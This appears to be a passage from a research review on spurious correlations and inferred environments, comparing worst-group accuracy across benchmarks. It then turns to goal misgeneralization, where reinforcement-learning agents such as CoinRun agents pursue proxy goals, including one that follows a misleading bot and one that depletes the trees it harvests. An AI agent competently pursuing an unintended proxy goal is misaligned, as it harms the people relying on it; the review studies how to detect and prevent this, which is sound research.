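Time is a natural auxiliary variable for detecting malicious Android apps, since the mix of malware families changes from year to year. *TIF* (2025) applies invariant learning to that drift. It stresses that any division of the data must expose unstable information that the model can learn to ignore, which is ZIN's second condition in practical terms.

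*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses metadata to decide which examples to label. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples to send to an annotator, usually those on which the current model is least certain. A model that relies on backgrounds is confidently wrong about many waterbirds on land, so this rule tends to skip the images that would correct it. The new method averages the model's uncertainty over each source, such as a camera, region or hospital, and requests labels mainly for examples from the source with the highest average.

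A source is only a noisy proxy for an environment. Spain and Portugal may have nearly the same birds in the same habitats, while Iceland differs, so taking equal numbers of images from each country would waste labels on near-duplicates. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues tested a new method on ColoredMNIST, where one of four sources contained the images with the reversed colour correlation. The method reached 70% worst-group accuracy with 106 labels, while equal sampling from the sources needed 360 and choosing single images by uncertainty needed 736. The advantage shrank as they mixed the environments within each source.

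They also tested it on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node images from five hospitals, after making the hospitals' shares of the data unequal. The method needed 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy on the worst hospital, while equal sampling needed 464. Equal sampling needed fewer labels to reach 70%, 5 compared with 21. A badly chosen source variable does less harm here than in ZIN, because it wastes some labels but does not cause an invariance penalty to remove a useful feature.

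Auxiliary information can also indicate which features to keep. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) uses auxiliary labels that experts design to depend on the hidden factors relevant to prediction and to exclude spurious variation. ZIN instead needs a variable along which the spurious features change. Both approaches rely on someone who understands the data to supply the missing information.

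*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a statistical check on the chosen environments. It requires at least one input feature to share 0.05 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) of mutual information with the environment, on the reasoning that an invariance penalty otherwise has nothing to act on. It also checks whether the inputs account for any association between environment and label. The first requirement is misleading for a method like IRM. In both of ColoredMNIST's original environments, half of the images are red and half of the shapes point to each label, so neither feature shares any information with the environment. These environments would fail the check, even though they let IRM tell shape from colour. They differ in the relation between colour and label, which a test on the inputs alone cannot detect.

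## How close do inferred environments come to true group labels?

On the four most common benchmarks, worst-group accuracy averages about 80% for the best methods without group labels, about 82% for methods that use them and about 64% for plain ERM. Inferred groups therefore seem to provide most of the improvement over ERM that true labels do, but these averages also depend on how researchers tuned each method, which network they used and how the benchmarks are built.

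### Scores by level of supervision

Two recent methods are among the leaders without group labels. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, keep the features of an ERM network and replace its last layer with an ensemble of 15 simple classifiers. Their method is called DPE. Classifier $j$ has one learned point, or prototype, $p_j^{(k)}$ for each class $k$, and it favours the class whose prototype is closest to the features $f(x)$:

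$$P_j(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(-D(f(x),p_j^{(k)})\big)}{\sum_{k'}\exp\big(-D(f(x),p_j^{(k')})\big)}.$$

Here $D$ is a scaled distance between the two vectors after normalizing their lengths. The ensemble averages the 15 probabilities. Averaging identical classifiers would give no benefit, so an extra loss term pushes prototypes of the same class towards right angles to each other. Each classifier also trains on a different random sample of validation images, with equal numbers from every class. Ideally, some waterbird prototypes will represent waterbirds on water and others waterbirds on land. Using 15 prototypes per class instead of one raised worst-group accuracy by 3.7% in relative terms, and adding more had no further effect. To and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the diversity helps.

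In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) create synthetic images for the rare groups. They cluster the training images of each class in the feature space of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, and fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion to imitate each cluster. They add generated images, mostly from rare clusters, to the training set. To retrain the last layer, they replace DFR's group-balanced set with a second generated set that is balanced across the clusters.

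The table lists worst-group accuracy by the group labels each method uses. BAM is another error-based method.

| Group labels used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| Validation, for fitting and tuning | DPE | 94.1% | 90.3% | 75.3% | 70.8% | 82.6% |
| | DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 81.5% |
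| | SSA | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% | 81.3% |
| | ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% | – | 78.7% | – |
| Validation, for tuning only | MAT | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 81.8% |
| | AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | 78.6% |
| None | XRM with group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| | MAT | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| | BAM | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| | DPE | 94.1% | 84.6% | 70.9% | 68.9% | 79.6% |
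| | SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | – | – | – |
| | ERM | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% | 63.9% |

The scores for group DRO, DFR and SSA come from To and colleagues, and those for XRM, BAM, AFR and ERM come from Pezeshki and colleagues. The MAT scores come from Bayat and colleagues, and those for ProME, SAGE and DPE come from the papers that introduced them.

DPE scores the same on Waterbirds with and without group labels, probably because the validation set is balanced, so drawing equal numbers of each class from it gives nearly equal groups even without group labels. On CelebA, where the validation set is as skewed as the training set, DPE loses 5.7 points without group labels. DFR shows the same pattern in the benchmark study by Yang and colleagues. It scores 89.0% on Waterbirds both with and without group labels, but on CelebA it scores 86.3% with them and 73.7% without. SAGE's 89.5% on Waterbirds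 is cleaner evidence because SAGE does not use the benchmark's validation images.

### How much came from validation labels

Many methods that need no group labels for training have relied on them for tuning. Pezeshki and colleagues collected scores with and without group labels in the validation set. The table adds scores for the two versions of MAT.

| Method | Waterbirds, with and without | CelebA, with and without | Average of four datasets, with and without |
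|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 78.7%, 64.5% | 77.8%, 41.7% | 73.4%, – |
| JTT | 86.7%, 71.2% | 81.1%, 48.3% | 76.2%, 58.9% |
| LfF | 78.0%, 75.0% | 77.2%, 53.0% | 68.9%, 56.9% |
| MAT | 88.1%, 88.1% | 90.5%, 89.9% | 81.8%, 79.8% |
| ERM | 66.4%, 66.4% | 55.1%, 54.3% | 66.9%, 63.9% |

Without validation labels, JTT and LfF do worse on average than ERM. EIIL also does worse on the three datasets for which it has a score, averaging 57.0% compared with ERM's 62.9%. A user without group labels who chose one of these methods because of its published results could have ended up with a worse model than ordinary training would produce.

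The missing labels are probably not the only reason for these drops. The label-free scores for JTT and LfF match those of Yang and colleagues to the decimal, while the scores with labels come from the original papers, so the two columns also differ in code and tuning. The size of the drop also depends on what replaces the labels. When Yang and colleagues removed validation labels within their own setup and selected models by worst-class accuracy, the methods lost less than two points on average. JTT's original experiments also kept the setup fixed but selected models by average accuracy, and the loss on Waterbirds was 24 points.

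Validation labels also help ERM. On two text datasets, ERM models chosen with these labels did nearly as well as group DRO, which trains on group labels. ERM reached 74.0% on CivilComments and 72.0% on MNLI, compared with 73.8% and 73.4% for group DRO in the same experiments.

Refitting the last layer with group labels can hide differences between environment-inference methods. *ProME* compared four versions of its first stage on Waterbirds. Their worst-group accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the last layer was refitted on group-labelled validation images, and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. The version with no invariance penalty scored 90.7% after refitting. ProME's high final score is therefore weak evidence that its inferred environments are good.

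### XRM and the oracle

XRM infers environments from the held-out mistakes of two networks. Group DRO averages 80.4% with these environments and no group labels, compared with 80.5% with human labels in the same experiments. This is the best evidence that inferred groups can replace true ones, since both versions used the same second stage and the same tuning effort.

However, the oracle could have been stronger. Its Waterbirds score was 86.5%, while *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* lists 90.6% for group DRO and Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4%. On average, XRM is 1.6 points behind the group DRO scores in the first table. The XRM paper names JTT, at 58.9%, as the second-best method without labels, but BAM averages 79.8% in the same table.

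The match with the oracle also depends on the second-stage training method. Pezeshki and colleagues tried two simpler methods with the same groups. One gives every group equal total weight, and it averaged 76.4% across four datasets with XRM's groups and 78.7% with human ones. The other discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. It averaged 68.9% with XRM's groups and 73.6% with human ones, and on CivilComments it scored only 44.6% and 71.1%, respectively. Group DRO is probably less sensitive to errors in the groups because it adjusts their weights during training, so an inaccurate group matters less once its loss is low.

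XRM was also tested on five datasets from DomainBed, where training leaves out whole sources of data, such as all sketches. The learner was CORAL, which makes the features' covariances similar across environments. Accuracy on the worst test source, averaged over the five datasets, was 49.4% with XRM's inferred environments, 49.3% with recorded ones and 46.7% for ERM. On DomainNet, however, average accuracy was 35.9% with XRM's environments and 42.0% with recorded ones. XRM infers only two environments, which may be too few to represent DomainNet's six image styles.

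### SubpopBench

Most papers test a new method on a few datasets where ERM is known to fail. SubpopBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, selected the best on the validation set and repeated it with three random seeds.

They distinguish four ways in which training and test data can differ:

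- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with the label in training but not at test.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some values of an attribute are rare in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are rare in training.
- **Attribute generalization:** some values of an attribute appear only at test.

Real datasets usually combine several of these types, so Yang and colleagues classified each dataset by its dominant type. Waterbirds, for example, has the first three.

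With no group labels at any stage, existing methods consistently improved on ERM for spurious correlations and class imbalance. They made little difference for attribute imbalance and did slightly worse than ERM for attribute generalization. DFR, using class labels in place of group labels, had the best average over the 12 datasets, at 66.2% compared with 59.9% for ERM. Nearly half of that difference came from the CheXpert chest X-ray dataset, where DFR scored 75.8% and ERM 41.7%. CRT, which retrains the last layer with equal numbers of examples from each class, averaged 66.1%. Balancing the classes can therefore account for much of the apparent robustness to unknown groups.

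Separate experiments on features and classifiers support the same conclusion. Balancing only the training of the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance. Balancing only the training of the features changed it by less than half a point in both cases. For attribute imbalance, balancing feature training raised it by 1.1 points, while balancing last-layer training did not raise it. So DFR's assumption that ERM learns good enough features seems to hold only for some kinds of shift.

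Error-based reweighting did poorly outside its usual benchmarks. LfF scored below ERM on nine of the 12 datasets and averaged 52.9%. JTT averaged 60.1%, about the same as ERM.

DPE may be an exception to the pessimistic result on attribute generalization. On the standard ERM network, it raised worst-group accuracy from 76.8% to 87.9% on ImageNetBG, which changes the backgrounds of familiar objects, and from 48.0% to 54.0% on Living17, which tests on unseen subtypes of animals. But ERM alone reached 86.4% on ImageNetBG with longer training and stronger data augmentation, and adding DPE raised that by only 1.7 points. On NICO++, DPE scored exactly 50.0% and several other methods 33.3%, with no variation between seeds. This suggests that the worst group has only a few test images, so the difference could be one or two of them.

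### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute for group labels

Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy works far better on average than choosing by overall accuracy, but Yang and colleagues found that the advantage varies greatly between datasets. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each criterion loses compared with stopping at the best possible moment.

| Dataset | Chosen by worst-class accuracy | Chosen by overall accuracy |
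|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The rule works best when the model's main fault is poor accuracy on a rare class, as in MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict patients' deaths from clinical notes. In CelebA, blond men are only 6% of the blond class, so a model could misclassify all of them and still get 94% of the class right. Worst-class accuracy falls when a model does poorly on blond people in general, but barely changes when it fails only on blond men.

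Worst-class accuracy does not help when a spurious feature works equally well for every class. On validation data like ColoredMNIST's training pool, the colour rule is right on 85% of each class and the shape rule on 75%, so worst-class accuracy would favour colour. The choice is much easier on Waterbirds' balanced validation set, where a background rule is right on only half of each class. Delzer and Bender argue that earlier evaluations overestimated how robust methods would be in practice because such validation sets contain ample minority examples.

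### Differences between papers

Gaps of a few points between methods are often smaller than the differences between papers testing the same method. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 66.4% in the XRM paper, 69.1% in SubpopBench, 73.2% in the SAGE paper and 74.9% in the ProME paper. To et al. raised it to 77.9% by training longer and randomly cropping and flipping the images. The same changes raised DPE from 91.0% to 94.1%, so without them DPE would be behind DFR's published 92.9%.

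The text model matters just as much. *UNMASK* (2026) tested several methods on MNLI with two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa. ERM scored 62.1% with BERT and 71.3% with RoBERTa. JTT barely changed either score, while DFR fell to 37.9% with BERT but scored 70.9% with RoBERTa. The worst group had only 87 examples, so one more correct answer raised the score by more than a percentage point. Three methods tied at 77.01% with RoBERTa because each got an average of 67 of these examples right.

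Copied baseline scores also make results hard to compare, because they differ between papers. EIIL scores 78.7% on Waterbirds in the XRM and ProME papers but 87.3% in the table of Garg and colleagues. For LfF on CelebA without validation labels, Pezeshki and colleagues list 53.0% and Luo and colleagues list 24.4%. Papers can also use the same dataset name for different tasks. The SAGE and SubpopBench papers both report results on MetaShift, but they use different tasks built from the same photographs of cats and dogs. SAGE's 79.1%, the best label-free score in its own paper, is therefore not directly comparable with ERM's 82.1% in SubpopBench.

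Method rankings also differ between benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared SubpopBench scores across datasets. Methods that did well on Waterbirds were only slightly more likely to do well on CelebA, and tended to do worse on NICO++. Scores varied about as much on NICO++ as on Waterbirds, so saturation does not explain the difference. A method's high rank on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on a new problem.

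### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

People chose the groups used to score every method in these tables, so the scores don't reflect whether a method protects a model against unannotated shortcuts. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) argues that labels in the validation set are needed to specify which biases to address. This fairly describes the benchmarks, where success means robustness to one named cue, but scoring methods this way doesn't measure whether they can discover unknown shortcuts.

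The choice of datasets also favours some assumptions. Waterbirds and CelebA became standard because ERM fails on them, and in both the misleading cue is easy to learn. XRM assumes that a network learns the spurious feature first, which is true of these datasets largely because of how they were chosen. XRM did much worse than ERM in Pezeshki and colleagues' own experiments with colour as the invariant feature, which shows that the assumption does not always hold.

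Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct. Suppose 2% of patients are ill, and the two groups are the ill and the healthy. A model that correctly classifies 60% of the ill and 99% of the healthy has a worst-group accuracy of 60%, and 55% of its positive diagnoses are correct. A model that correctly classifies 90% of each group has a worst-group accuracy of 90%, but only 16% of its positive diagnoses are correct. The better choice depends on how harmful a false alarm is, which worst-group accuracy does not take into account.

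### When inferred groups beat human ones

On ColoredMNIST, group DRO scored 69.7% with the environments XRM inferred and 10.1% with the human annotations, which were the two original environments. Colour predicts the label more accurately than shape in both original environments, so group DRO relies on colour. XRM's environments separate the images where colour predicts the label correctly from those where it doesn't, so group DRO switches to shape.

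So XRM won on this dataset because the recorded environments were too similar, and a person who labelled the colours could have supplied equally good groups. This dataset also accounts for XRM's whole advantage in Pezeshki and colleagues' seven-dataset average, where XRM's groups score 78.1% and human groups score 70.1%. On the other six datasets, human groups average 80.1% and XRM's average 79.5%.

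Human groups can also be too small. On MNLI, the method that shrinks every group to the size of the smallest scored 52.4% with human groups and 72.0% with XRM's. The smallest of the six human groups has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so shrinking all six to that size keeps less than 5% of the data. The method probably kept more with XRM's groups.

A third possibility is that human groups are too coarse. Luo and colleagues retrained the last layer of the same ERM network on real validation images balanced by human groups, and on generated images balanced by cluster. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy reached 82.6% with the generated set and 62.8% with the real one. They suggest that portraits of blond men, for instance, vary in ways a gender label does not capture, and that balancing the clusters controls some of this variation. But they ran DFR, the real-image method, only once, without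 its usual averaging over repeated samples or its $\ell_1$ penalty. DFR's published score on CelebA is 88.3%, so the real images are much better than this test suggests. On Waterbirds, where the human groups match the way the images were made, the real set was slightly ahead, at 89.7% to 88.6%.

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) systematically varied the groups on four datasets. Some groupings improved overall performance by more than 0.07, while others reduced it by up to 0.08 and left the model worse than ERM. Random groupings and those that ignored the combination of attribute and label tended to do harm. The paper suggests that badly chosen groups may explain some earlier reports that bias mitigation does not work. Human labels are therefore a demanding standard for inferred environments only if they record the attribute that misleads the model.

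### Several cues and larger models

Tests with more than one misleading cue are much rarer. On the version of ColoredMNIST with an added patch, even SCILL, which was designed for such cases, fell well short of the accuracy possible from shape alone. Waterbirds has only one annotated cue, so a method's score on it does not show how the method would handle a second.

Better pretraining improves worst-group accuracy even without a special method. Yang and colleagues found consistent gains when they replaced image networks pretrained on ImageNet with ones pretrained on larger and more varied collections. Pretraining with labels usually worked better than pretraining without them. A larger collection presumably contains more birds in unusual places, so the network starts with features that depend less on the background.

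Large pretrained models can also help find the groups, as CLIP does in SAGE. SAGE relies on both CLIP and Stable Diffusion, although Luo and colleagues describe it as independent of external models. Both models were trained on vast numbers of captioned images, which may well have taught them to represent backgrounds separately from birds. On Waterbirds, adding generated images targeted at rare clusters raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%, while adding images from an unmodified Stable Diffusion lowered it to 70.5%.

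Most networks in these comparisons are small by current standards. ResNet-50, the usual image network, dates from 2015, and BERT dates from 2018. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa improved ERM on MNLI as much as some mitigation methods did with BERT, so inferring groups could help a much stronger model less than these tables suggest. The benefit would not necessarily disappear, since the best methods in UNMASK still improved on ERM by nearly six points with RoBERTa.

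## Does the search for unknown spurious cues help prevent goal misgeneralization?

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, to maximize a numerical reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. A classifier makes a similar mistake when it mislabels pictures because it relies on their backgrounds. Searching for unknown cues can help prevent goal misgeneralization if the two goals diverge in at least a few training situations. If they never do, the information needed to tell them apart has to come from new situations and from a person who judges them.

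### The coin at the end of the level

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains the problem with the now-standard example of CoinRun, a platform game. The player starts each level on the far left and must get past obstacles and monsters to collect a coin on the far right, the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. But the coin was also at the right end of the new levels, so this test could not distinguish an agent that heads for the coin from one that heads right.

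Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) made that distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by moving the coin to random places at test time. Their agents still avoided obstacles competently, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it was collecting coins only when it happened to run into them.

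Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns little reward in the new situation and its behaviour is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents than under a mixture of policies (rules for choosing actions) that have no goals. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the first mixture and 30 under the second. Lower values mean more probable behaviour, so this policy counted as goal-directed. A policy that got stuck when its starting point moved had values of 72 and 69, so it counted as a failure of skill. The calculation is impractical for large problems. Neither paper's definition requires the agent to represent a goal internally, because "goal" here describes behaviour.

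### Proxy goals and spurious features

The problem closely parallels shortcut learning in images.

| Waterbirds | CoinRun |
|---|---|
| Invariant feature: the bird | Intended goal: reach the coin |
| Spurious feature: the background | Proxy goal: reach the right end |
| Minority examples: birds on the wrong background | Levels where the goals diverge: the coin is elsewhere |
| ERM minimizes average loss | Ordinary training maximizes average reward |
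| Some labels may be wrong | Some rewards may be wrong |

Shah and colleagues classify image shortcuts as cases of goal misgeneralization. Their examples include a skin-cancer classifier that detected rulers, a pneumonia classifier that detected which hospital had taken the X-ray, and a wolf classifier that detected snow. Their definition covers any learning system. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit a different goal. Capable here means that a little further tuning would make the model perform well. The failure on Waterbirds meets this definition well, since refitting only the network's last layer corrects most of it.

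Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, because goals and capabilities are hard to separate in a classifier. In reinforcement learning, an agent's goal corresponds roughly to knowing what earns reward, and its capabilities to knowing how the world works. The distinction matters because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. One of Shah and colleagues' agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot and scored far below a policy that moved at random.

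The proposed remedies also overlap. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) lists Just Train Twice and minimax-regret training, a reinforcement-learning method, as ways to amplify evidence against unintended goals. It lists IRM as a way to constrain a policy by invariance. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse training environments might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward, but they did not test this. The case for applying invariance penalties to agents therefore still rests mainly on the analogy.

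### When a few training levels distinguish the goals

More varied training is the simplest remedy. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level at test time. But a designer must realize that the coin's position matters before deliberately varying it, and Shah and colleagues regard anticipating all the relevant kinds of variation as a core difficulty.

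*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a method that does not need to know the proxy goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly does substantially worse than possible on the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible in the other levels, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the optimum. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, pursuing the proxy lowers the average reward by at most 0.001. Training that stops within that distance of the optimum can therefore produce a policy that pursues the proxy, and this policy may then fail in nearly every level after deployment.

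Minimax-regret training replaces the average with the worst case. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward it earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The method looks for the policy that minimizes the largest regret over all levels. If the agent can see which level it is in, a perfect policy would have zero regret in every level. Any policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and on any mixture of levels after deployment. The guarantee holds however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original training mixture, as long as the search can reach them.

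The objective resembles group DRO, with levels in place of groups and regret in place of loss. A method that maximized the lowest reward would concentrate on mazes where walls cut off the cheese, because every policy gets zero reward there, even though the agent can learn nothing from them. Using regret avoids this problem because regret in those mazes is zero.

In practice, the adversary is an algorithm that stores levels with high estimated regret and repeatedly trains the agent on them. PLR, a simple version, can only reuse levels drawn from the original mixture. ACCEL, which is more flexible, also makes small random edits to stored levels. If the agent always heads for the corner, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret and fill the store.

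Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods in three grid worlds, varying $\alpha$ from one level in 100,000 to one in ten. In two of them a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese, which was usually in a corner in one world and on a dish in the other. In the third, Keys and Chests, the agent collected keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening them. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze at 1%. ACCEL succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share tested, but only when a separate algorithm calculated the best possible reward in each level.

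Ordinary training failed because the distinguishing levels were too rare to have much effect on the average. Memorization does not explain the failure, since training generated new levels at every step and the agent had no fixed set of exceptions to memorize.

The method also needs no assumption about whether the proxy is easy to learn. On ColoredMNIST, shape and colour both predict the label imperfectly, so the pooled data are not enough to tell which one is spurious. If the reward in CoinRun is correct, however, reaching the coin always earns it, while reaching the right end sometimes does not. A few levels where the two goals differ are then enough to identify the coin as the intended one, provided that training gives those levels enough weight.

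### When no training level does

If $\alpha$ is zero, the original mixture never produces a distinguishing level, so there are none to reweight. PLR has none to reuse, and ACCEL can succeed only if its edits happen to create one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in a situation that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization, much as Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data alone cannot identify invariant features.

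*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) creates this situation by removing the mismatched images from the Waterbirds training set, so that bird and background agree in all 4,555 remaining images. Its method, DivDis, therefore learns several classifiers and chooses between them afterwards. It needs unlabelled images from the new setting, including some in which bird and background don't match.

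DivDis trains one network with several output layers, or heads. Every head must predict the training labels correctly. On the unlabelled images, the method makes the heads' predictions as close to independent as possible by minimizing their mutual information:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\big\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of head $i$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the joint distribution of two predictions is from independence. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could use the same feature as the other and output the opposite, which would maximize their mutual information. Another loss term keeps each head from assigning all the new images to one class.

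A person then labels the images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head with the most correct answers. The person can also compare heatmaps of what each head uses. On composite images in which a digit and a vehicle both predicted the label, one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, and a single label was enough to choose between them. Nobody had to name the spurious cue in advance, which is usually harder than recognizing the correct label.

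With 16 labels, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy on the altered Waterbirds task. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, or 36.0% when the same labels were used to choose the better network, so most of the gain came from making the heads differ. With four labels, DivDis also beat two methods that used 128 labelled images from the new setting. But the unlabelled images suited DivDis because they came from the benchmark's balanced validation set, where bird and background are independent, and the loss rewards heads whose predictions are independent. If the two cues agreed in 90% of a set with balanced classes, a head that predicted the bird perfectly and one that predicted the background perfectly would have a mutual information of 0.37 nats, and training would push them away from the right answer.

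Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address this weakness. Their method, ACE, asks two heads to disagree only on the new examples where they already disagree most. With heads $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the loss on the unlabelled data is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i\in T_{01}}\big[\ell(0\mid x_i,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x_i,\theta_2)\big]+\frac1k\sum_{i\in T_{10}}\big[\ell(1\mid x_i,\theta_1)+\ell(0\mid x_i,\theta_2)\big].$$

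$T_{01}$ contains the $k$ examples for which the first head is most likely to answer 0 while the second answers 1, and $T_{10}$ contains the $k$ examples for which the opposite answers are most likely. The user sets $k$ by choosing a lower bound on how often the two concepts differ. With 1,000 new images and a bound of 10%, each set contains 50 images, and the heads may agree on the other 900.

Across six datasets, ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the concepts differed in 10% of the new data. With a bound of 50%, it did badly whenever they differed in less than 50% of the data. The user therefore has to estimate the rate of disagreement. Daniels and colleagues propose a way to infer this rate from validation loss, but they used test information to choose the method's threshold. They also acknowledge that the heads can disagree because of irrelevant features, in which case it is possible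 that none of them has learned the intended concept.

ACE and DivDis are not obvious replacements for reweighting when the training data contain exceptions. On the unaltered Waterbirds data, ACE reached 70.9% worst-group accuracy and DivDis 67.7%, compared with 51.1% for ERM in the same experiments. XRM with group DRO did much better in separate experiments, though the ERM baseline there was also stronger.

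### ACE on CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had already applied an earlier, proprietary version of ACE to the coin problem. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right end, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward. ACE used images from both kinds of level to learn two possible reward functions. Both matched the training rewards, but one rewarded reaching the coin and the other reaching the right end. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each function and picked the correct function. The agent then trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen function as its reward.

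| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only 3.6 points better than blindly moving right, which fits the view that it collected coins by accident. The ACE agent did 16.2 points better than the same baseline. In one level, it turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall at the end. This is good evidence that ACE changed the agent's goal.

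Armstrong and colleagues describe their method in the paper's title as a solution to goal misgeneralization, which is too strong because the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. They did not report results for an agent trained with the true reward on the new levels, so it is unclear how many of these misses reflect a lack of skill. The ACE agent also had extra training on the new levels that the standard agent did not, which may explain some of the gain. The person's choice supplied a single bit of information that the training levels lacked.

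### Where agents differ from classifiers

Unlike an image classifier, which is trained on the correct label whatever it predicts, an agent learns only about the actions it tries. This caused ACCEL's clearest failure, which occurred in Keys and Chests. Without a separate algorithm to calculate the best possible reward, ACCEL estimated regret as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level minus its current reward. Training levels had three keys and ten chests, while distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so the agent rarely earned a high reward in the distinguishing levels by chance. The regret estimate for those levels was therefore too low. As a result, the adversary selected too rarely the levels that would have corrected the agent, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

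Agents also change the situations they learn from. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent earned a reward for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back faster when more were left. While the agent was clumsy, cutting faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to cut sustainably. When the researchers allowed regrowth to stop completely, the agent never recovered. Reweighting its past experience could not have prevented this, because the goals of cutting quickly and cutting sustainably only diverged once the agent was skilled enough to deplete the trees.

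A single agent can also contain more than one proxy. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases and kept going right. A method that used the critic as its reference model would identify the wall as a cue but could miss the actor's tendency to move right.

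Finally, the intended goal may be the easier one to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow objects. XRM assumes that a network learns the spurious feature first, so a similar method for agents would turn this one away from yellow even if yellow objects were the goal. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn in general, because proxies often depend on simpler features or provide feedback more often, so the assumption is plausible for many agents, but a designer cannot rely on it.

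### When the reward itself is wrong

Minimax-regret training depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels it emphasizes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be faulty in those levels. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for reaching the corner whenever the cheese is somewhere unusual. A mouse that goes to the cheese then has high regret in those levels, so the adversary trains it to go to the corner. Mislabelled birds cause the same problem for error-based reweighting.

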